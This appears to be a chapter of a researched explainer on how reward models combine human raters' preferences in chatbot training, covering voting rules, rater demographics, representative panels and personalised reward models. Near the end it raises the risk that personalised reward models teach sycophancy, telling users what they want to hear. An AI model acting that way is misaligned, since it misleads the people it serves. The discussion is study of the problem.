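In jury learning, a practitioner decides whose judgement counts before the model labels anything. Chatbot developers make a similar decision when they hire raters. The raters compare two or more responses and record which they prefer, producing preference data. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The reward model normally receives no information about the raters, so it gives each response a single score, even where raters with different values disagree.

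### From choices to scores

OpenAI described this process for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. The reward model gives every response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction:

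probability that a rater prefers a to b = exp(r(a)) ÷ [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% for a response that leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

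### When 30% of raters outweigh 70%

Suppose 70% of raters choose answer a over answer b with probability 0.6, and the other 30% do so with probability 0.05. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, the share of choices for a is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435

To fit this share, the reward model has to score b about 0.26 points above a, although most raters lean towards a. This happens because the second, smaller group nearly always chooses b, while many of the first group's choices cancel out. If each rater instead cast one vote for the answer they usually prefer, a would win by 70 to 30. With these probabilities, the reward model scores b higher whenever the second group makes up more than about 18% of the pool.

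This isn't necessarily unfair, even if every choice expresses a real preference. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people choose more consistently when they see a bigger difference between two answers, so the larger group may hardly care and the smaller one may care a lot. But people can also be consistent about trivial matters, such as British spelling, and inconsistent about serious questions that they find hard.

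Reinforcement learning can then turn a narrow majority preference into near-uniform behaviour. In its simplest form, training maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original language model. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of b over a by exp(0.26 ÷ β). With β = 0.1, a model that was originally equally likely to give either answer would give b 93% of the time after training, even though raters chose b only 57% of the time.

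### Why pooling amounts to a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. Here, an answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

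With two answers, the one that gets more choices has the higher Borda count. With three, the result can differ from a majority vote. If 60 raters rank the answers a, b, c, 40 rank them b, c, a, and everyone chooses consistently, b has the highest Borda count even though most raters rank a first.

| Answer | Share preferring it to a | Share preferring it to b | Share preferring it to c | Average |
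|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores b highest, although 60% of raters prefer a to b. Its best-fitting scores predict that 58% of raters would choose b over a, but only 40% did. Without c in the data, a would have scored highest. A developer can therefore reverse the order of two answers by adding a third that nobody ranks first.

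A Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 raters pretended to like b least, b's average would fall to 40% and a would win with 60%. A contractor who never sees other people's choices would struggle to exploit this, but an organised group of users giving feedback might be able to.

Other voting rules have different weaknesses, and the choice between them affects the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules pick three different winners. The Borda winner is the first choice of only six voters, the fewest of the three options, and loses to one rival by 13 to 10 in a direct vote.

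Neither a majority vote nor a Borda count measures how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. If these users make up 80% of raters and always choose those answers, the reward model will favour leaving the grant out. This saves most users a little reading, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

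The result changes if the better-off users barely mind and choose almost at random. If they pick the answer with the grant 45% of the time, and low-income students pick it 98% of the time, it is chosen in 56% of comparisons overall and the reward model scores it higher. So whether low-income students hear about the grant can depend on how randomly the better-off users choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of an answer from comparisons alone.

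The Borda result assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparison for every pair of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real datasets are far from these conditions. HH, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, has only one rater per prompt, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Raters' values then mix only when the reward model generalises from one prompt to similar ones, and the data don't show how often two people would have disagreed.

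HH allows a test of pooling, because raters chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
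|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model recognised helpful answers almost as well as the first model did, but it preferred the harmful answer nearly seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness. The raters had followed different instructions, but differences in values should affect a reward model similarly, since its input includes neither the raters' instructions nor their values.

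### Who the raters have been

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. Its screening test partly measured how closely candidates' judgements matched the researchers' own. This favours people who already share the researchers' standards, as does the screening in Goyal and colleagues' toxicity study.

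The chosen contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI also hired a second group without a screening test. Its members agreed 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the first group did. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data.

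OpenAI took this as evidence that the model hadn't simply learned its own contractors' tastes. That conclusion is reasonable for similar people, but the second group came from the same two companies, so the test can't show how well the reward model would predict the choices of, say, retired people or people who have never done online work.

OpenAI asked the contractors about their backgrounds, but the survey was voluntary and anonymous, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes. OpenAI had done the same in an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where the 21 raters who replied were more likely to be white and American. Anonymity protects the raters but prevents anyone from checking whether people with different backgrounds chose different answers. A small group of raters can also supply most of a dataset. HH had 115 raters, but 28 of them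 made most of its roughly 169,000 comparisons, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Later documents are less informative. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about six families of models by August 2025. The companies mostly explained what they asked raters to do, but disclosed little about how they selected and trained the raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis especially criticizes recent documents for not describing how the companies collected human feedback. Researchers have since had to rely on public datasets that record who the raters are. These can show whether groups' preferences differ, but not whose preferences shaped a commercial chatbot.

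### What people ask and which models they prefer

Groups can prefer different models even if everyone has the same taste, because they ask about different things. Suppose one model wins 70% of comparisons about travel and 40% of those about programming, whoever is judging. If older people ask half their questions about travel and half about programming, the model wins 55% of their comparisons. If younger people ask a fifth of theirs about travel and the rest about programming, it wins 46%, so the two groups would rank it differently.

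*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows that different groups raise somewhat different topics. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. The participants included samples matched to the British and American censuses on age, ethnicity and gender, but as a whole they were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

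Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics. After accounting for the type of conversation, 11% of the possible links between an identity and a topic were statistically significant, where chance would produce about 1%. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But there was a lot of overlap, and 84% of small clusters of very similar messages came from a mix of people at least as diverse as a random draw.

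Participants from different regions also ranked the models differently. Compared with the overall ranking, one of the smaller Llama models fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those from Africa. Chance could explain much of this, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings varied a great deal between random samples of 100 people, and the shifts they highlight are the largest for each model.

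Kirk and colleagues used the same data to simulate a developer letting a panel of raters pick one model for everyone, then measured how highly other people had rated that model. Panels of 10 or 20 people picked a poorly rated model more often than panels of 100. In the US sample, panels of 100 white people seemed to do slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but they did worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of Americans who saw it alongside three others.

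HUMAINE, a much larger comparison of models, found the biggest differences between age groups. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and Britain compare 28 models. Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on each of four qualities. The researchers used an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties and gives each model a separate adjustment for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics.

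A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older participants.

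Some movement in the ranks is inevitable, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Each demographic group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so an average model appeared in about 130 to 190 of them, which gives its win rate a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have moved the ranks about as much for ethnicity as for age. The larger figure for age is probably not just noise. This argument is rough, because the statistical model also shrinks small differences towards zero, and does so more strongly where groups vary little.

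The study can't show whether older people have different tastes or ask different questions, since participants chose their own topics. The researchers work for Prolific, the recruitment platform that supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that it matters who the raters are, but they have published their data, so others can check the results. The dataset has since grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026).

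HUMAINE also suggests that safety is hard to measure this way. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on "trust, ethics and safety", compared with 10% when choosing the overall winner. Most conversations were ordinary requests for information, so the two models had little opportunity to differ on safety.

### Choosing between the same answers

Differences in taste are easier to isolate when everyone sees the same answers to the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, did this with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for tips on public speaking, in a local language. They chose among four answers to each prompt: a default one from Meta's Llama model and three picked to express different values. In most sets, those three covered one of the two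 dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, with an answer at each end and a balanced one.

The distributions of preferences were very similar in all five countries. On average, people leaned towards the balanced answers, but every country had some people who preferred traditional answers and some who preferred secular ones. In the World Values Survey, by contrast, countries differ clearly on the same two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because their prompts were everyday ones, while the survey's questions cover matters such as God, abortion and national pride.

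The researchers probably overstate how much people within a country differ. Each participant saw only about seven prompts per dimension, and the main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time. An American's position on each dimension therefore rests on about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the three non-default answers would still land at or near one end of the scale about 30% of the time.

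People chose Llama's default answer over three alternatives 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Careless clicking would pull the figure towards 25%, but about 72% of Indian participants would have had to choose at random to explain India's result. The differences between countries could reflect values, since the default answers usually leaned secular or towards self-expression. They could also reflect the quality of the wording, since Llama generated the answers in English and professional translators then put them into the other languages.

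### Answers that raters never see

Raters can't express a preference for an answer they aren't shown. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and the English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. When they drew four answers from one model, as a developer might do to collect preferences, usually none of the four was traditional. A religious rater who asks for help with grief would then have to choose among four secular replies, and the reward model would learn nothing about that rater's wish for a religious one.

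To measure the consequences, the researchers had GPT-4o act as a rater that always preferred one kind of value, and trained Llama models on its choices. With the original answers from PRISM, which came from 21 different models, the trained models moved little towards the preferred value. When a single model instead wrote the four answers together, with instructions to make them represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, though GPT-4o was also the judge. The experiment suggests that recruiting more varied raters achieves little if the answers they compare are alike.

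Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how different people chose between the same answers, which they can't do with HH or PRISM. The median participant made 67 comparisons, enough to study individuals as well as groups.

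### Similar averages in advice on everyday dilemmas

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found little difference between demographic groups. They used a language model to help write 2,262 short dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit being just as scared. Ten people from a pool of 550, most of them living in the US or Britain, judged each dilemma. The table shows how often raters chose the action that expressed a given trait.

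| Trait | England | US | Women | Men | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 41% | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% |

The largest gap in the table is five percentage points, between the youngest and oldest groups on empathy. This gap would be about 2.6 standard errors if every judgement came from a different person, but each rater judged around 40 dilemmas, so the real margin of error is wider. These figures are good evidence that none of these groups generally favours much more assertive or impulsive advice than the others.

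These figures are weaker evidence that the groups agree on particular dilemmas. Each figure averages hundreds or thousands of judgements, so disagreements in opposite directions would cancel out, as they did in Goyal and colleagues' toxicity ratings. The researchers also deliberately varied which action the circumstances favoured, which keeps the averages fairly close to half. Each dilemma had ten raters, too few from each group to compare the groups on individual dilemmas, and the published breakdown doesn't include race or politics. The results are therefore compatible with HUMAINE's age differences, which concern whole conversations on topics that participants chose.

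Individual raters often disagreed about a dilemma even though the groups had similar averages. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 language models for advice on the same dilemmas, 20 times each, and told them to recommend one action. Where the human raters split about evenly, the models still gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time on average. Models from different companies also tended to agree with one another. Training on a single reward score could produce this uniformity, as in the calculation with β. But the study tested only finished models, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from the effect of the text the models learned from.

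## Choosing and weighting raters when training on preferences

Ordinary preference training combines raters' choices by something close to a Borda count, whether or not the developer intended it. A developer who wants more control over whose preferences a chatbot learns can change who is in the rater pool, model raters separately, or change the rule that combines their preferences. Researchers have reported gains from all three, but some of their raters were simulated, and the largest gains with real raters may have causes other than better representation.

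### Drawing raters by lottery

Citizens' assemblies, which advise on policy, often choose members of the public by sortition, a lottery designed to produce a panel that resembles the population. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) apply sortition to raters and call the method Democratic Preference Optimization. They drew panels from the 1,394 people who had rated answers for PRISM, using quotas to make each panel resemble US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A group that makes up half the population could have between 45% and 55% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members.

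Many different panels can meet the quotas, and the lottery assigns a probability to each. This gives every rater i a chance of selection, πᵢ. The algorithm makes the smallest of these chances as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Let Lᵢ be the model's average loss on rater i's comparisons, and let k be the number of seats. Training on a single panel minimises

panel loss = (1/k) × Σ Lᵢ, summed over the panel's members

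The other version of the method keeps every rater and uses the chances of selection as weights:

weighted loss = (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ, summed over all raters

Rater i sits on the panel with probability πᵢ, so the average panel loss over all possible draws equals the weighted loss.

Suppose people over 55 make up half the population but only 20 of the 100 raters in a pool, and a 20-seat panel gives ten seats to each age group. An older rater's chance of selection is 10/20, or 0.5, and a younger rater's is 10/80, or 0.125, so each older rater counts four times as much as a younger one in the weighted loss. Unequal weights reduce precision, so these 100 raters give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones. A single panel is less precise still, because it uses only 20 people.

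Sana and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes with Direct Preference Optimization, which fits a language model to raters' choices without a separate reward model. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 test questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. It then ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table shows results for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters. The score is the average number of rival answers, out of four, that GPT-5.2 ranked lower.

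| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The panel model beat the model trained on the full, unweighted data 61.8% of the time. The weighted model beat the unweighted model 52.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback produces models that better reflect the public's values.

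### Other explanations for the panel's lead

The published Bradley–Terry scores imply that the panel model would beat the weighted one about 59% of the time. This gap must have a cause other than representation. The weighted model's loss equals the panel loss averaged over all possible draws, so representation should have helped both models about equally.

Luck is one possible explanation, because the researchers drew only one panel, and its 145 members may have given unusually clear or consistent ratings. The published margins of error account for variation between test questions but not between panels.

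The amount of repetition also differed. Every model received 3,538 training updates, which amounts to two passes through the full dataset, about 12 through the US sample's data and about 20 through the panel's. The trained models rank in order of repetition, with the smallest and most repeated dataset first. All the models started from versions of Llama with no chat training, so extra passes over the same conversations might simply have made them better at answering questions.

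Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by retraining the panel and US-sample models with fewer updates, so that their parameters changed about as much as those of the other two models. The models ranked in the same order, and the gaps between them shrank slightly. But the panel model was still trained on each comparison about 12 times. A better control would be to train a model on comparisons from 145 raters drawn at random without quotas, for the same number of updates. If that model did as well as the panel model, the quotas would not be the reason for the panel model's lead.

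The two-point gain from weighting could come from limiting the influence of the most active raters, whatever their demographics. In the unweighted data, someone who made 100 comparisons counts ten times as much as someone who made ten. The weighted loss gives raters with the same chance of selection equal weight, however many comparisons they made.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the US, yet the panel model beat the model trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time. That is hard to explain if the benefit came from representing Americans. An AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers. Its five rankings of the same answers largely agreed, but Americans might still have ranked them differently.

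### Quotas as stand-ins for values

The quotas apply to each attribute separately, so a panel could have the right share of women and the right share of Black members without including a single Black woman. Political affiliation is not one of the seven attributes, although annotators' beliefs have tended to predict toxicity ratings better than their race does. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

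Changing a group's share of the rater pool has little effect if its members' preferences are close to everyone else's. Suppose 60% of group A and 50% of group B prefer an answer. Raising B's share from 20% to 50% reduces overall support from 58% to 55%. Quotas matter more on questions where groups differ sharply, but an average over 3,000 questions can hide these.

### Inferring a rater's preferences from a few choices

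A developer can also keep the pool as it is and give the reward model information about each rater. In *variational preference learning*, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, that information comes from a few of the rater's own choices. One network, the encoder, reads them and produces a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that summarises the rater's preferences. The reward model then scores an answer using both the text and z. Training maximises

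average log P(rater's choice | the two answers, z) − β × (distance between z's distribution and a standard bell curve)

The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second, weighted by β, discourages the encoder from memorising individual raters. The method needs only a record of which choices came from the same person, not demographic data.

Poddar and colleagues tested variational preference learning with two simulated users. GPT-4 scored pairs of answers for helpfulness and honesty, and one user always preferred the more helpful answer while the other preferred the more honest one. With GPT-2, a small language model, the method predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a shared reward model. The shared model had little chance of doing well because the researchers had removed the pairs on which both users agreed. When two equally common users always disagree, a model that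 can't distinguish them will be right half the time.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the method can fail without any obvious sign. The reward model can learn to ignore z and predict choices from the text alone, which makes it a shared reward model again. With four types of simulated user and a three-billion-parameter Llama model, this happened at every value of β they tried. Accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for an ordinary shared model.

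Their remedy pairs each user with an imaginary one who made the opposite choice every time. Training pushes the encoder to give the two users mirror-image summaries, which it can do only if z carries information about their choices. This raised accuracy to 61.6%. Kim and Kim didn't test the remedy on real raters, whose preferences may not fall neatly into four types.

### Shared scores with personal weights

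Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler design that borrows from recommender systems. One model gives each answer several scores, R₁, R₂ and so on, which are the same for everyone. Each rater has a set of weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

reward for rater i = Σ wᵢₖRₖ(answer), summed over the shared scores

Suppose raters share two scores for each answer but weight them differently. Answer a scores 2 and 0, and answer b scores 0 and 1. For a rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a has a reward of 1.6 and b has 0.2, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that this rater will choose a 80% of the time. For a rater with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it predicts only 40%. Training finds the shared scores and the weights together. When a new rater joins, the developer keeps the shared scores fixed and fits only that person's weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than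 training a whole reward model.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on two sets of real raters. They used 1,286 people from PRISM, half for training and half as new raters, and fitted each person's weights from about four comparisons. In the other dataset, 40 workers chose between summaries of Reddit posts. Half of these workers were new, with 50 comparisons each. PAL, another personalised method, describes each rater as a mixture of a few learned prototypes.

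| Method | PRISM, raters in the training data | PRISM, new raters | Reddit summaries, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 64.0% | 61.0% | 64.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6% | 58.2% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |

Only LoRe beat the shared model for new raters. It led by ten points on PRISM, where it had about four comparisons per person, but by 2.4 points on the Reddit summaries, where it had 50 per person. PRISM's raters chose their own topics, many of them controversial, so their preferences may have differed more. The shared model may also have been weak on PRISM because its 4,096 weights were fitted to about 2,500 comparisons.

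*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a shared model is harder to beat when it has more data. Ryan and colleagues kept PRISM raters with at least five comparisons, questions that seemed suitable for personalisation, and answer pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. An eight-billion-parameter shared model predicted 64.3% of new raters' choices, compared with 58.2% for variational preference learning and 54.2% for PAL. The shared model had an advantage because it trained on the unfiltered data. A developer would have the same advantage, because a shared model can learn from people who made too few choices for personalisation. The study didn't include LoRe, so it is unclear whether LoRe would keep its ten-point lead over this stronger baseline.

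The SynthesizeMe method has a language model explain a person's past choices and write a short profile of them. It keeps the explanations that help predict the person's other choices, and adds some of the past choices to the prompt. With an AI judge that had not been trained on the dataset, this raised accuracy on PRISM from 52.8% to 55.2%. Giving the judge the person's demographics instead raised it to 54.1%. Adding profiles to the well-trained shared model made no reliable difference. As in the annotation studies, a person's past choices seem somewhat more useful than demographics, but neither adds much to a good shared model.

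### A jury of reward models

Personalised reward models suit a chatbot that can answer each user differently, but a platform's moderation policy has to be the same for everyone, so someone must choose a rule for combining preferences. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury of LoRe-style reward models. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Jury learning averages jurors' predicted ratings, whereas this voting rule uses only their rankings, so a juror can't gain influence through extreme scores.

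Freedman compares four rules:

- Plurality chooses the answer with the most first places.
- Instant runoff repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first places and passes those votes to each juror's next choice.
- Copeland's method chooses the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests.
- A Borda count chooses the answer that beats the others most often on average.

Suppose 30 jurors rank a traditional, a moderate and a progressive answer as follows.

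| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Traditional | Moderate | Progressive |
| 4 | Moderate | Traditional | Progressive |
| 4 | Moderate | Progressive | Traditional |
| 10 | Progressive | Moderate | Traditional |

The traditional answer wins under plurality, with 12 first-place votes. It also wins under instant runoff, because the moderate answer drops out and its 8 votes split evenly, leaving the traditional answer ahead of the progressive one 16 to 14. But the moderate answer beats the traditional one 18 to 12 and the progressive one 20 to 10, so it wins under Copeland's method and a Borda count.

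Freedman's experiment produced a similar split. She simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by assigning them weights on six moral values, such as care, equality and respect for authority. Juries of 30 then chose among answers written by Claude Opus 5 to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came equally from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On the other two, plurality and instant runoff chose the 16th-century juries' favourite, while Borda and Copeland chose the 20th-century juries' favourite.

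The 16th-century jurors agreed with one another more than the other jurors did, so their first-place votes were more concentrated. The outcome also depended on which jurors were drawn. On the two questions where the rules produced different winners, the most frequent winner under a given rule won only 41% to 80% of 200 random draws of the mixed jury. Two developers who used the same rule, but each convened their own jury of 30, could therefore get different answers.

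Freedman prefers instant runoff because language models often write several versions of the same answer. If 60 jurors prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B, A wins under plurality. But if the model writes two versions of A and A's supporters split evenly between them, B wins with 40 votes to 30 for each version of A. Under instant runoff, one version of A drops out, its votes pass to the other, and A still wins.

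The proposal also covers changes in values over time. A developer periodically recruits new raters, fits their weights to the existing shared scores, and retires older jurors. If the population's values move by at most δ between rounds and the jury keeps raters from the last ω rounds, Freedman proves that out-of-date jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. Keeping jurors longer makes the jury larger but more dated. The proof applies only to values that the fixed shared scores can express, so a new moral concern might require new scores.

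Freedman set the simulated people's weights by hand and chose questions likely to divide them by century, so her experiment shows that voting rules can matter but not how often they would. Her reward models ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs in the same order as the simulated people's true preferences, while LoRe correctly predicted 71% of real people's choices on PRISM. Real people's inconsistency explains some of that gap, but a jury that modelled real people would probably still vote less accurately than Freedman's.

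### Protecting the worst-off group

A voting rule can leave the same minority on the losing side every time. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead trains the language model to make the lowest group's average reward as high as possible:

maximise [lowest average reward of any group − β × (distance from the original model)]

*MPO* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, using the weights that make the highest achievable total as low as possible. A group's weight therefore depends on how poorly the model serves it, whereas in Democratic Preference Optimization it depends on the group's share of the population.

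Averaging everyone's rewards and maximising the lowest are two ends of a range. The 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues uses this range in its proposal for "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, which would measure how well a model serves each juror separately and then combine the results with a stated formula. One family of formulas is

welfare = (average of uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is juror i's rating of the model's answers, and a larger α gives more weight to the least satisfied jurors. The formula gives the ordinary average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the lowest rating as α grows.

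| | Jurors' ratings | α = 0 | α = 1 | Very large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9, 9, 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Model 1 is better at α = 0 and model 2 is better at α = 1, so publishing only one benchmark figure would hide a choice about fairness. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may need simulated jurors for training, but want people to check the final evaluation. GPT-5.2's rankings in the sortition study don't meet that standard, because one AI model judged on behalf of the whole public.

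Max-min training has difficulty with rewards learned from comparisons, because comparisons determine only the differences between a person's scores. Adding 4.5 to every score of the third juror wouldn't change any predicted choice, but it would raise that juror's ratings of the two models to 5.5 and 9.5. Model 1's lowest rating would then be 5.5 and model 2's would be 5, so max-min training would favour model 1 instead of model 2. The shift wouldn't change which model has the higher average, since it adds the same amount to both averages.

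To make different users' rewards comparable for training, Poddar and colleagues replace each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer the answer to others in the data. This puts every user's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The new scores show how an answer compares with the alternatives, but they don't measure how much a bad answer would harm that user.

### Privacy and harmful preferences

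Sortition raises the same privacy problem as jury learning, since developers must record facts such as raters' religion and ethnicity. Personalised reward models can work without demographic data, but they need a history of each person's choices, which may also reveal private information. SynthesizeMe turns that history into a readable profile. For the largest Llama model tested, GPT-4o mini judged that 56% of the profiles strongly matched what the person had said they wanted from a chatbot. When the researchers paired profiles with random people, the figure was 46% to 47%, so the profiles revealed only a little about individuals.

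*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that doesn't use rater identities. It learns from the share of raters who chose each answer and predicts both an average reward and how much the reward varies. Comparisons alone can't determine both quantities, since doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The researchers therefore add two rough quality labels for each answer, from other reward models or AI judges. Like a soft label, the predicted variation can show that an answer is divisive but not who objects to it.

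A more accurate model of someone's preferences can also do more harm. If a rater prefers answers that flatter them or confirm a false belief, a personalised reward model will learn to score those answers highly. Accuracy tests can't reveal the problem, because they count every correctly predicted choice as a success. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalisation could increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and amplify extreme views.

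A jury limits the influence of any one rater, but it doesn't protect against a harmful preference that most jurors share. Max-min training could make this worse if the least satisfied group is the one whose harmful requests the model refuses. Ryan and colleagues recommend combining personalised reward models with strictly enforced ethical guidelines. Whoever writes those guidelines decides which of the raters' preferences the model may ignore.

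## AI models as annotators

A developer can also give written guidelines to a language model and have it do part of the raters' work, such as comparing answers, labelling comments or scoring responses. No rater then has to disclose their religion or race. But the model's judgements still match some people's views better than others', so a developer who chooses a model and its instructions also chooses whose views the labels reflect most closely.

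### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has used a method of this kind, called Constitutional AI, since 2023. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave and why. Claude uses this document to write practice conversations and suitable responses, and to rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on the results. People used to do this kind of ranking, as when OpenAI paid contractors to rank responses for InstructGPT.

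Human raters still do some of this work. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it engages workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training section of the next system card, from November. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of training, as does a summary of Gemini's training data from Google (2026). These descriptions don't give the share of preference comparisons that people make.

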